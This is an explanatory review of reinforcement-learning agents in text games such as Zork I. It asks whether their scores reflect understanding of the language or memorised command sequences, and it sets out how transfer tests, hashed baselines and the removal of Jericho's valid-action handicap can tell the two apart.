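# Do Text-Game Agents Understand the Game or Memorise It? Transfer Tests Between Similar Games

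## Text games and the two ways an agent can score well

A text game, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game that describes its world in words and takes text commands, which the player types or picks from a list. Will Crowther wrote the first one, Colossal Cave, in 1976. Zork followed in 1977 from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Infocom later divided it into Zork I, Zork II and Zork III for home computers. In *Zork*, their own account of the game, Lebling, Blank and Anderson describe a maze of rooms containing hundreds of objects, some of them treasures and some magical tools.

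Since about 2015, researchers have trained agents on text games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts itself to collect more. These games appeal to researchers because playing them well seems to require understanding language. An agent that gets far in Zork I may have grasped the game semantics, meaning what the words mean in the game world, such as that a lantern gives light or that a locked door needs a key. Or it may have memorised which commands earned rewards at which points. Memorising would work just as well if each sentence were replaced by a serial number, and it can produce the same score as understanding.

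### The hope that text games would test understanding

Researchers were building agents for text games before they had programs that could read the games' English. In *Knowledge-Gathering Agents in Adventure Games* (2004), Hlubocky and Amir presented an agent that kept track of a small adventure world, but they had altered the game to print logical formulas instead of English. They expected their hand-made translation to guide later work on language. In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay gave their agent the English descriptions, and it learned from reward alone. They argued that a player who cannot see the game's underlying state must understand the text to act. Later that year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues tested their agent with reworded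 actions and concluded that it was extracting meaning and not simply memorising strings.

*The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition* (Atkinson, Baier and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest that ran from 2016 to 2018. The organisers complained that most game contests give the player a list of legal moves, whereas in a text adventure the player must first work out which actions are possible. They suspected that this would take more than a good method for assigning credit to actions. Across 20 games, a program that ignored the text and chose at random among eight stock commands, such as "north" and "take all", collected an average of 1.66 per cent of the available points. Only one of the four entrants beat it, with 2.56 per cent. Many of the points came from starting the game, picking up whatever lay in the first room, or walking in some direction, so we can infer very little about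 a program's reading from scores this low.

Researchers now use text games to test large language models too. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) uses Zork to examine how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini interpret descriptions and choose actions, and *TextQuests* (2025) is a benchmark of text games for long chains of reasoning.

### A few turns of Zork I

Zork I opens in a field west of a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) prints a trained agent's turns from that point on. The agent opens the mailbox, takes the leaflet inside, walks round to the back of the house, opens a window and climbs through, which earns 10 points. The living room has a large oriental rug. The agent enters "push rug", and the game replies that the rug has moved, "revealing the dusty cover of a closed trap door". The agent opens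 the trap door, collects a sword and a brass lantern with "take all", and enters "down", which earns another 25 points. After the trap door crashes shut and the game prints "It is pitch black. You are likely to be eaten by a grue", the agent turns on the lantern.

In reinforcement learning, each command is an action, and each rise or fall in the score is a reward. The text the agent receives at each step is an observation, which in these experiments consisted of the game's latest reply, the inventory and a description of the location. An episode is one play of the game from start to end, which Hausknecht and colleagues cut off after 100 valid steps if the agent had neither died nor won. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards in an episode is its trajectory.

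The game engine keeps a complete record of where every object is, which doors are locked and what the other characters are doing. This record is called the state. The agent never sees it, and a single observation rarely reveals it. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a locked blue chest. What the player should do next depends on whether she picked up a blue key some rooms ago, but the description of the chest is the same either way. Even the reply "Taken" doesn't identify the object, since it can follow an attempt to take a key or an apple.

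The standard formal description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present action, whatever happened earlier. A POMDP consists of seven parts, $(S, A, T, \Omega, O, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, and $A$ the set of actions, here text commands.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In Zork I most of these probabilities are 0 or 1, though a thief turns up at random.
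- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the command that led to it.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 25 points that lies five steps ahead is worth $25 \times 0.9^5$, or about 14.8 points, now.

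The agent's task is to choose actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This definition doesn't mention language, so the task would be the same whether the observations were sentences, pictures or arbitrary codes.

### Jericho and the DRRN

The agent in the white house was playing through Jericho, a framework that Hausknecht and colleagues built to connect learning agents to text games that people wrote for human players. Jericho gives the agent the game's score as reward. Because the maximum score varies widely between games (350 points in Zork I, 7 in Zork III), researchers usually divide the score by the maximum and report this normalised score.

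Finding a command that does anything is hard, because a vocabulary of 700 words yields 240 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. Jericho therefore offers optional aids called handicaps. The most important one here is the valid-action handicap, which probes the game engine at each step and lists the commands that would change the game state.

The agent itself was a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN, the design that He and colleagues had introduced. It gives every command on the list a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward, discounted as above, if the agent takes that command now and goes on playing by its current policy. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, write the version used with Jericho as

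$$Q_\phi(o, a) = g\big(f_o(o),\, f_a(a)\big).$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $a$ is a candidate command. Two neural networks act as encoders: $f_o$ turns the observation's text into a vector of numbers, and $f_a$ does the same for the command. A third network, $g$, takes the two vectors joined end to end and returns a single number. The symbol $\phi$ stands for all the adjustable weights in the three networks.

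Training changes $\phi$ so that the estimates agree with one another and with the rewards. The agent stores its experience as small records $(o, a, r, o')$: an observation, the command it took, the reward $r$ that followed and the next observation $o'$. It then draws records from this store and reduces the temporal-difference loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\phi(o', a') - Q_\phi(o, a)\Big)^2,$$

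where $a'$ runs over the commands available after $o'$. The first two terms form a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best command at the next step. The loss is the squared gap between that target and the old estimate.

In play, the agent does not always take the command with the highest Q-value, because it would then never discover anything better. It draws a command at random with the softmax probabilities

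$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q_\phi(o, a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q_\phi(o, a')\big)},$$

in which $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the chance of choosing $a$ after observing $o$, the sum runs over the commands now on offer, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent favours high values. Yao and colleagues leave $\alpha$ at 1.

In the printed turns, the agent's chosen commands in the living room had Q-values of 23.47 for pushing the rug, 26.00 for opening the trap door, 28.88 for "take all" and 31.94 for "down". The first three earned no reward. On an unrewarded step, the loss is zero when the Q-value equals $\gamma$ times the best Q-value one step later. Each of the first three Q-values is almost exactly nine tenths of the next, which fits a discount factor of 0.9, the value He and colleagues used. For "down", the target is the reward of 25 plus 0.9 times 7.35,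 the Q-value of turning on the lantern, or about 31.6. The 25 points for going down have therefore spread backwards, one step at a time, as far as the rug, and this calculation doesn't require the agent to know what a rug is. With $\alpha$ at 1, the softmax makes "down" more than 400 times as likely as the next best command.

### A sequence, a table, or the meaning of the words

Suppose that three agents each reach the cellar with 35 points.

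One agent has stored a list of commands that once worked and enters them in order, without using the observations.

Another agent has stored a table in which each row holds the exact text of an observation, a command and a Q-value. At every step, it looks up the current text and picks the command with the highest Q-value. This agent does use the text, but only as a label to tell one point in the game from another. Basic Q-learning works this way, and as He and colleagues point out, it needs an entry for every pairing of state and action, so the table soon grows too large to manage. That is a reason to use a neural network, but the network may still do no better than imitate the table.

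The other agent computes its Q-values from what the words mean. It gives "turn on lantern" a high value in the cellar because the observation describes darkness and lanterns give light.

If the line about the grue changes to a sentence that none of the three agents has seen, such as "You cannot see a thing down here," the agent with the list still enters "turn on lantern" because that command comes next. It is right by luck, since it would have entered the same command and failed if the lantern had been left upstairs. The agent with the table finds no matching row and can only guess, although it has been in this cellar many times. The agent that uses meaning should still prefer the lantern, because the new sentence also describes darkness. It can still fail if it misreads an unfamiliar phrase, or if it understands the room but plans badly.

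Real agents may not fit any of these descriptions cleanly. A neural network returns a number even for a sentence it has never seen, so a network that has memorised will not stop at new text, but its number may bear no relation to the meaning. A network may also treat two sentences alike because they share words, which is more than a table does but well short of understanding. One agent can combine all of these behaviours. For example, it might prefer commands that begin with "take" in general, but go east in one forest clearing only because it has memorised the exact wording of that clearing's description.

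Watching the agent play does not distinguish these cases. Later in the printed episode it takes a painting from an underground gallery, for 4 points, and drops it on the next turn. In the room beyond it drops the sword too, keeps the leaflet and climbs a chimney. Dropping things opened the way up, although it looks like the play of an agent with no idea what a painting is. The list of valid commands did not include "up" while the agent held the sword, but did as soon as the sword was on the floor. The agent could have worked this out from the description of a narrow chimney, or stumbled on it in one of the thousands of episodes it had played before.

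### Why the training game leaves the question open

The game awards points for commands that succeed, whatever the reasons behind them, so three agents that enter the same commands in the same states get the same score. Testing them on something new could still separate them, but usually there is hardly a test at all. Both Hausknecht and colleagues and Yao and colleagues report the average score over the last hundred episodes of training, by which point the agent has passed through the same rooms, with the same descriptions, many times. Chance events separate the agents only a little. If a thief steals the lantern, a fixed list of commands fails, but a table still works as long as it already contains the texts that follow.

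Even a game designed to require understanding can fail to test it for this reason. Narasimhan and colleagues built a small house with four rooms and wrote its quests so that careless reading would mislead. In one quest the player learns "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", and must eat rather than sleep. An agent that only counted words could not tell this quest from its opposite, and it completed about 46 per cent of quests. An agent that read the words in order completed all of them. This shows that word order mattered, but a lookup table of under 6,000 entries would also have completed every quest. The house had at most three descriptions for each room and twelve for the quests, which gives no more than 144 pairings of room text and quest text, each with 40 possible commands.

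Hausknecht and colleagues acknowledged that training and evaluating their agents on individual games was enough for a proof of concept but did not demonstrate general play. They proposed keeping Jericho's scored games as a test set for agents trained on other games. Côté and colleagues had already built TextWorld, a program that generates text games, partly so that researchers could train an agent on one set of games and test it on another with the same rules but different rooms, objects and wording.

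## How fixed rewards and lists of valid actions make memorising enough

Memorising works in a game if the actions that earned reward in one episode earn it again in the next, and if there are few enough commands for the agent to try them all. Most text games meet the first condition because little in them happens by chance. They fail the second because a player can type millions of different commands, but Jericho's valid-action handicap reduces the choice to a few dozen.

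### Rewards, transitions and the random seed

Rewards are deterministic if the same action in the same state always earns the same number of points. The first climb through the kitchen window in Zork I earns 10 points in every episode, so an agent can learn the exact reward from one climb. If the climb earned either 0 or 20 points with equal probability, a table could still store the average of 10, but the agent would need many climbs to estimate it.

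Transitions are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise the game is stochastic, as *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) uses the term. A game can have deterministic rewards without deterministic transitions, or the reverse. In Zork I, entering the house through the window always earns 10 points, but the thief comes and goes at random.

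Computer games draw their chance events from a random number generator, a calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same series. Jericho lets researchers fix the seed, so the thief turns up at the same moments in every episode, provided the agent enters the same commands. Jericho comes with a winning walkthrough for each supported game. To replay one, a user must first reset the game with the right seed, according to Jericho's *Frotz Environment* documentation.

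With a fixed seed, replaying a memorised sequence of commands therefore always gives the same results, but a memorised table is only partly reliable. If the agent takes a one-turn detour, the next chance event may use a different random number, so the same command after the same observation can have a different result.

Hausknecht and colleagues set no seed in the original Jericho runs, so the games kept whatever randomness they had. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao and colleagues fixed one seed for each game in their main experiments and cited the Jericho paper as precedent, although that paper only lists a fixed seed among the available handicaps. DRRN scores from the two papers therefore come from games with different amounts of randomness.

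### When playing becomes graph search

*Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (Zelinka, 2018) points out that a game reduces to a graph search if its transitions and descriptions are both deterministic. Each state is a node in the graph, and each command is an arrow from one node to another. An arrow always leads to the same node and gives the same reward, so a program can follow the arrows, record where they lead and pick the path with the highest total reward. It needs the descriptions only to recognise states it has already visited, and a unique number for each state would work just as well. Once the program has found a good path, it can repeat the same commands every time it plays.

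Zelinka trained an agent on six games that offer the player a choice of actions at each step. The agent reached the best possible reward in the four fully deterministic games, which had between 18 and 76 states. In Machine of Death, which has random transitions and at least 200 states, it averaged 15.4 against a best possible reward of about 21.4. In Star Court, which has random transitions, some randomness in its descriptions and at least 420 states, it averaged −2.2, and the best possible reward is unknown. The two random games were also the largest, so we cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from randomness and how much from size.

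Some methods deliberately exploit determinism. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the commands that led to each one. It picks a promising situation, uses the game's determinism to return there, and then tries random commands from a supplied list. It updates the archive when it reaches a new situation or finds a better route to a known one.

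Madotto and colleagues tried this on ten games where the player must walk through rooms to find a coin. The shortest solution takes 30 commands, and the only reward comes at the end. Go-Explore found 30-step solutions after about 205,000 interactions with the game, while two Q-learning agents needed more than 500,000 and ended with longer routes. They used the routes Go-Explore found in other games to train a separate network, which they then tested on new games, rather than treating such a route as evidence of language understanding.

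### Adding chance to the game

Researchers working with Atari games had met the same problem some years earlier. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for testing agents, originally started every episode in the same state and had no randomness after that. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit this. It stores every history of actions and screens it has been through, follows the best one, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one.

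The remedy proposed there is called sticky actions. At each step there is a 25 per cent chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. The following scores compare the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns Q-values from the screen:

| Game | Brute, no chance | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no chance | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
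| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were deterministic, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score barely fell. The Brute identifies each moment by everything that has happened since the episode began, so one randomly repeated action puts it in a history it has never recorded. Starting each episode from a different point is a weaker remedy, because the rest of the episode is still deterministic and methods like the Brute still do well.

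Sticky actions expose an agent that has memorised a sequence of actions, but they may not expose one that has memorised which action to take for each observation. After a small disturbance, the second agent will usually reach an observation it has already memorised, as it can after the thief visits in Zork I.

Yao and colleagues gave each episode a new seed to check whether chance would change their results. They compared a normal DRRN with one that used hash encoding, which replaces each text with a fixed random vector. Identical texts still get the same vector, but similar texts get unrelated ones, so the agent cannot use what the words mean. Both agents averaged about 17 per cent of the maximum score over twelve games. With fixed seeds, the normal agent had averaged 21 per cent and the hashed agent had done no worse. Chance lowered the scores but gave the normal agent no advantage. They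 suggest that unexpected transitions lower Q-values in general, but that the agent can still memorise which observations and actions lead to the higher ones.

This was a small check, with only one run of each game. The drop came mainly from three games, Dragon, Zork I and Zork III, so the other nine provide little evidence about the effect of chance. Even in those three, the randomness was mild, consisting of events such as the thief's visits and an occasional rewording of a description. A table can handle a few alternative wordings with an extra row for each. The result shows that memorising still works under the ordinary randomness of these games, but it might fail under stronger randomness.

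### How Jericho finds the valid actions

Jericho builds commands from templates, which are patterns such as "put ___ in ___" with up to two blanks. A typical game has about 200 templates and a vocabulary of 700 words. If any word can go in either blank, the number of possible commands is

$$200 \times 700^2 = 98{,}000{,}000.$$

Only about 10 to 100 of these do anything in a given state, according to a blog post by Microsoft Research. To find them, Jericho goes through the following steps:

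1. It lists the objects that the player could interact with. It takes them either from the nouns in the observation or from the object tree, the game's internal record of which object is inside which room, container or pair of hands.
2. It saves the game.
3. It fills the blanks of a template with a combination of the listed objects and enters the resulting command.
4. It compares the object tree before and after. If the tree has changed, the command goes on the list of valid actions.
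5. It restores the saved game and repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other combination and every other template.

Most of the reduction comes from the first step. Zork I has 237 templates and 697 words, which make 115 million possible commands. With ten objects in reach, at most 237 × 10 × 10, or 23,700, are left to test. Testing then removes nearly all of those. Jericho's quick-start guide gives an example from the game's opening field, where four valid actions remain: "south", "open mailbox", "west" and "north".

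The procedure can miss a valid action, because a few commands change something that the object tree does not record. It also does not check whether a command is sensible. For example, "throw light at window" is valid in the kitchen of the white house because it moves the lantern.

### Hidden facts in the list

Jericho tests commands on the real game, so the list can contain information that the player has not yet seen. In Microsoft Research's example, the list includes "take off watch" when the observation has not mentioned a watch. A human player would have to discover the watch first, perhaps by examining the character's clothes. Yao and colleagues make the same point about "unlock box", which is valid only if there is a locked box.

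Such a clue helps a DRRN because it puts the right command among a handful of candidates, where the agent will soon try it. The DRRN scores each command separately and does not infer, as a person might, that there is a box and that it may hold something useful.

The list can also make up for what the agent cannot observe. Take the locked blue chest from TextWorld, whose description is the same whether or not the player has the key. Suppose that an agent sees only this description and has memorised that "unlock chest with key" is the best command there, and that "go east" is the next best. Without a list, it would go on trying to unlock the chest with a key it did not have. With a list, the unlocking command appears only when the player is carrying the key, so the agent goes east without it and unlocks the chest with it. It looks as if the agent remembers where it left the key, but the game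 engine has done the work. (Agents in Jericho usually see their inventory, which would solve this particular problem, but not that of an unmentioned watch.)

The list of valid actions helped in a similar way at the chimney in the Zork I episode. Without it, a player would have had to try the chimney, fail, and work out that the sword was in the way.

### A table with 4,000 entries

Yao and colleagues argue that the handicap makes the set of actions small enough to memorise. A made-up example shows the scale. Suppose that an agent meets 200 different observations in the part of a game that it explores, with 20 valid actions after each. A complete table of Q-values then has 200 × 20 = 4,000 entries. If the agent trains for 100,000 steps and spreads them evenly, it visits each entry

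$$\frac{100{,}000}{200 \times 20} = 25 \text{ times}.$$

In a deterministic game, one visit is enough to learn the immediate reward and the next observation. The other 24 visits leave plenty of time for later rewards to spread back through the table.

Without the list, each observation has 98 million possible commands. If the agent spent all 100,000 steps on a single observation and never repeated a command, it would try about 0.1 per cent of them. If it chose at random, its chance of finding at least one of the 20 valid actions in those steps would be about 2 per cent.

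The figure of 20 valid actions is realistic. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (Ryu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) shows a kitchen scene from Zork I with 17 valid actions. The training time is realistic too. Yao and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, and the original DRRN runs lasted 1.6 million interactions with the game, which would be 400 visits per entry.

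The figure of 200 observations is more doubtful. Observations in Jericho include the inventory, so picking up or dropping anything changes the text. Ten portable objects allow up to 1,024 inventories in a single room, and a table that required an exact match would need separate rows for each. An agent meets few of these combinations once it has settled on a high-scoring route, but it may meet many while it is still exploring. It will also visit rooms very unevenly, because every episode passes through the opening rooms and few reach the deeper ones. Memorising is therefore easiest near the start of a game and along routes the agent often repeats, which is also where these agents earn most of their points.

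### Learning with and without the list

Hausknecht and colleagues compared the DRRN with their own agent, Template-DQN, which has to build its own commands. It estimates one Q-value for each template, one for each word in the first blank and one for each word in the second, then combines the template and words with the highest values. Across the original set of Jericho games, the DRRN averaged 10.7 per cent of the maximum score and Template-DQN 6.1 per cent. The difference was larger in Zork I, where the DRRN scored 32.6 points and Template-DQN 9.9.

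Both agents used the list of valid actions, so this comparison does not measure the effect of removing it. The DRRN chose its commands from the list, while Template-DQN received extra training to favour the templates and words in it. The two also differed in other ways. Template-DQN had 1 million interactions with each game, compared with 1.6 million for the DRRN. It scored the parts of a command independently, so it could combine "take" with "north", and it tended to overestimate Q-values because it took the maximum over so many possibilities. The comparison does show that choosing from a short list is much easier than using the same list as a guide to writing commands.

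When researchers took the list away, their agents often learned nothing. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced KG-A2C, an agent that records facts about the game world in a graph and uses them to fill in templates. Like Template-DQN, it learned from the list but did not choose from it, and it reached about 34 points in Zork I. A version trained for just as long without the list scored nothing. The best argument for the handicap is that an agent that never finds a working command receives no rewards to learn from, whether by reading or by memorising.

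People manage without a list of valid actions because they can guess what a game is likely to accept. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people who knew text games to play Zork I for the first time without a walkthrough. Five reached about 40 points before a troll killed them, two reached about 70, and the other three died with between 5 and 15. The better players did as well on a first attempt as the agents did after long training.

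Ryu and colleagues used the list only during training, when their agent entered a random valid action on 30 per cent of steps and wrote its own commands on the rest. Tested without the list, it averaged 46.3 points in Zork I. When they left out the random valid actions, it scored zero in Zork I, Zork III and Reverb. An agent trained this way must at least be able to produce a working command by itself. But Ryu and colleagues tested it on the game it had trained on, so it may have memorised those commands and where they earned points.

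Another solution is to generate the list with a language model. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained GPT-2 on 426 transcripts of people playing text games, leaving out the games used for testing. The resulting model, CALM, reads the latest observations and proposes 30 commands that a human player might enter. A DRRN then learns from rewards which command to choose.

Yao, Rao and colleagues count 8 of 28 games in which this combination beat both the DRRN with the handicap and KG-A2C. In Inhumane it scored 25.7 points, while neither of the others got above 3. They suggest that CALM saves time by leaving out valid but pointless commands such as "throw egg at sword", and that it may sometimes find valid actions that Jericho misses. On average, though, the agent with CALM scored lower, at 9.4 per cent, against 10.8 for KG-A2C and 13.0 for the DRRN with the handicap.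 (The 13.0 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 10.7 per cent, because the set of games and some of the individual scores differ.) In Pentari the agent with CALM scored nothing, while KG-A2C scored 50.7 points out of 70.

CALM clearly draws on language, because its average score fell from 9.4 to 6.8 per cent when Yao, Rao and colleagues trained the same model on the transcripts without GPT-2's earlier training on ordinary text. But CALM's suggestions earn few points by themselves. An agent that chose at random from its 30 commands averaged only 1.8 per cent. The rest came from the DRRN's learning on each game, and the DRRN can memorise CALM's suggestions just as it memorises Jericho's. With 30 commands for each of 200 observations, the made-up table would grow from 4,000 entries to 6,000.

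Researchers still use the handicap with much more capable language models. The agent in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plays Jericho with instructions that list the valid actions and forbid any others.

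## What a transfer test can and cannot tell apart

A memorised Q-value is tied to a particular text. An agent may have stored that "push rug" is worth 23 points after the description of the living room in Zork I, but this doesn't help in a game that never prints that description. What the agent has learned about keys and lanterns in general should still help there. Transfer tests use this difference: researchers train an agent on one game (the source) and test it on another (the target).

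An agent that has only memorised the source game should do no better in the target game than an agent that has never played the source game. But doing better does not prove that an agent understands the game, because earlier training can help even an agent that reads nothing. An agent that reads well can also fail if the target game has unfamiliar rules. How much we can conclude depends on which parts of the agent the researchers carried over, what they measured and what they compared the agent with.

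What a transfer test can tell apart also depends on how far the target game is from the source. Irpan and Song (2019) point out in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that an agent may do well only with the random seeds it trained on, or may cope with every seed of its own game and still fail in a similar one. Giving each episode a new seed, as Yao and colleagues did, can show that an agent has memorised a seed, but showing that it has memorised the game requires testing it on a new one.

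### Three ways to move an agent

Researchers can carry over a DRRN's two encoders and its scoring network, $g$, in three ways:

| Design | Encoders | Scoring network | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Kept and fixed | Kept and fixed | Whether the agent can already play the target game |
| Frozen-encoder transfer | Kept and fixed | Restarted, then trained on the target | Whether the vectors learned on the source are useful in the target |
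| Continued training | Kept, then trained further | Kept, then trained further | Whether the source weights are a better starting point than random ones |

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the zero-shot case as one with no training on the target and no data from it. An agent with a memory may adapt during an episode, but it cannot carry what it learned into the next one. This is the most demanding design, because the agent must understand new text and give the right commands the highest Q-values, with no chance to correct its mistakes.

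Frozen-encoder transfer replaces the old scoring network, so it cannot show whether the agent had learned what to do. The new scoring network, like the old one, can memorise the game it is trained on, so a high score is evidence about the encoders only if it is higher than the score from the same training with other encoders.

The encoders may not capture meaning alone either. Yao and colleagues warn that a DRRN's encoders learn only from the temporal-difference loss, so their vectors can overfit to the source game's Q-values. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, had no clear place to divide representation from policy in their five-layer Atari networks, so they tried splitting the networks after the second layer and after the fourth.

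In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2019) copied every weight from the source agent into the target agent, froze none, and continued training on text games. An agent that does well after this training may have kept what it learned from the source game or replaced it.

Whether a transfer test shows a benefit from earlier training can depend on the test's design. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained a network on the standard version of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, using two common techniques against overfitting. They then tested it on a version with more and faster traffic, where it scored 5.8 with no further training. When they kept only the early layers, restarted the rest and trained all of them on the new version, it scored 0.7. When they kept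 the whole network and continued training it, it scored 25.4. A network trained from scratch on the new version for just as long averaged 4.8 over five runs, but those runs varied so much that only the 25.4 is clearly different from that average. A researcher who had tried only one of the first two designs would therefore have found no clear benefit from the earlier training.

### What to measure

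Let $h(t)$ be the agent's average score in the target game after $t$ steps of training there. Four measures are common:

- The zero-shot score is $h(0)$. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) estimates it from 50 episodes played before training on the target begins.
- The early reward is the average score over the first stretch of training on the target. Ammanabrolu and Riedl use the first 50 episodes, while *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the first 50,000 steps.
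- The final reward is the average score once the agent has stopped improving.
- The gap is the difference between the scores of one policy $\pi$ in the two games, $R(\pi, \text{source}) - R(\pi, \text{target})$.

Final reward is the weakest of these as a test for memorising, because an agent that trains long enough on the target game can memorise it too. Taylor and Stone (2009) point out in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that it is also hard to know when an agent has stopped improving. In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) class final reward as a measure of mastery and initial performance as a measure of generalisation.

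Early reward is more informative, but it reflects both what the agent carried over and how fast it learned. In a small game, 50 episodes may be enough to memorise a good route. Early reward is also a poor measure of frozen-encoder transfer, because the scoring network starts with random weights and the agent plays like a beginner however good its encoders are. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports this effect in a simulated walking robot. The transferred representation gave almost no initial advantage, even on tasks it had been trained on, because it contained no policy. For a frozen encoder, the score after a fixed amount of training is a better guide.

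Taylor and Stone also describe a ratio that takes in the whole of training. If $A_1$ is the total reward with transfer and $A_0$ the total without it, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A_0}.$$

With totals of 1,000 and 500, $r$ is 1. If the game also gave both agents 500 points regardless of how they played, $r$ would fall to 0.5, although neither agent had changed. Some text games award points just for starting, so their ratios are not comparable with those of other games. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures because no single measure is enough.

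### Two keys

Two made-up games show how these measures can mislead. Both have a corridor, a bedroom to the north and a shed to the east. In game A, a brass key in the bedroom opens a box in the corridor. In game B, an iron key in the shed opens a chest in the corridor. In both games, the agent scores 10 points for taking the key and 20 for opening the lock, and the description of the corridor includes the key's location. The agent starts in the corridor, has ten turns and cannot put a key down. Each turn, it chooses from a list of valid actions.

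Four agents train on game A and then play game B with no further training.

The sequence replayer enters "go north", "take brass key", "go south" and "unlock box with brass key". Game B has no brass key or box, so the replayer scores 0.

The hashed table has no rows for game B's descriptions, so it cannot use its stored values and picks actions at random from the list. It still averages 16.5 points out of 30. The list never has more than three actions, so an agent acting at random picks up the key in 76 per cent of episodes and opens the chest in 45 per cent.

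Another agent picks any command that begins with "take" or "unlock" as soon as one is listed, and otherwise walks at random. Each wrong turn into the bedroom costs it two turns. It needs two turns to take the key and four to open the chest, plus any wasted on the bedroom, so it gets the key unless it goes wrong five times in a row and opens the chest unless it goes wrong four times in a row. Its average score is

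$$10\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^5}\right) + 20\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^4}\right) \approx 28.4.$$

This agent transfers almost perfectly without reading any observations. "Unlock chest with iron key" is on the list only when the player has the key and is standing by the chest, so the agent doesn't need the description. Yao and colleagues noticed that an agent can judge commands like this by their wording alone. For example, "pick gold" usually looks like a good idea whatever the state of the game.

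The agent that reads goes straight to the shed and scores 30, which is 1.6 points more than the take-or-unlock agent. Score variation in real training runs could easily hide a difference that small. The gap between games can't help distinguish the agents, because it is zero for both.

Two changes to game B separate the take-or-unlock agent from the agent that reads. One is to add a decoy. Suppose the bedroom holds a copper key that opens nothing and earns nothing, and the player can carry only one key. The take-or-unlock agent now ruins half its episodes by going north first and taking the copper key, while the agent that reads still goes east.

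The other change is to remove the list. The take-or-unlock agent then has to write "take iron key" itself, which it cannot do because the word "iron" appears only in the observations it ignores.

| Agent | Game A | Game B | B with decoy | B without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence replayer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hashed table | 30 | 16.5 | 11.5 | about 0 |
| Take-or-unlock | 28.4 | 28.4 | 15 | about 0 |
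| Reader | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random choice | 16.5 | 16.5 | 11.5 | about 0 |

The reader scores the 30 points in the last column only if it can phrase its commands in a way the game accepts. This is a separate skill, and *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces* (2018) describes learning it as a large part of playing. An agent could understand that the iron key opens the chest and still fail because it typed "use key". To avoid this problem, a researcher can keep the list but add commands that do not work yet. If "unlock chest with iron key" were on the list from the first turn, the take-or-unlock agent would choose it ten times in a row and score nothing.

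Training on game B would hide most of these differences. Without the decoy, the game has only ten pairs of a situation and a valid action, so the hashed table would soon fill in the missing rows and match the reader's final score of 30. Only the first few episodes would show that it had started with nothing.

### What to compare the score with

A target score means little without a random agent's score for comparison, which would have shown that the hashed table's 16.5 points were no achievement. A small gap can also mislead. As Kirk and colleagues note, a random agent will probably have a gap of zero because it plays equally badly everywhere.

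A hashed agent shows how far the same learning method gets without using meaning. In frozen-encoder transfer, its random vectors contain nothing from the source game, so, as Yao and colleagues explain, transferring the agent to the target game is equivalent to training from scratch. In the other two designs, it can still carry over some of what it learned, because hashing gives identical texts identical vectors in both games. For example, a hashed neural network trained on game A might learn that "go north" is generally a good command. That would send it to the wrong room in game B, but would look like successful transfer in a game whose key was also to the north. The hashed agent's score therefore shows how much an agent can gain from exact repetitions alone.

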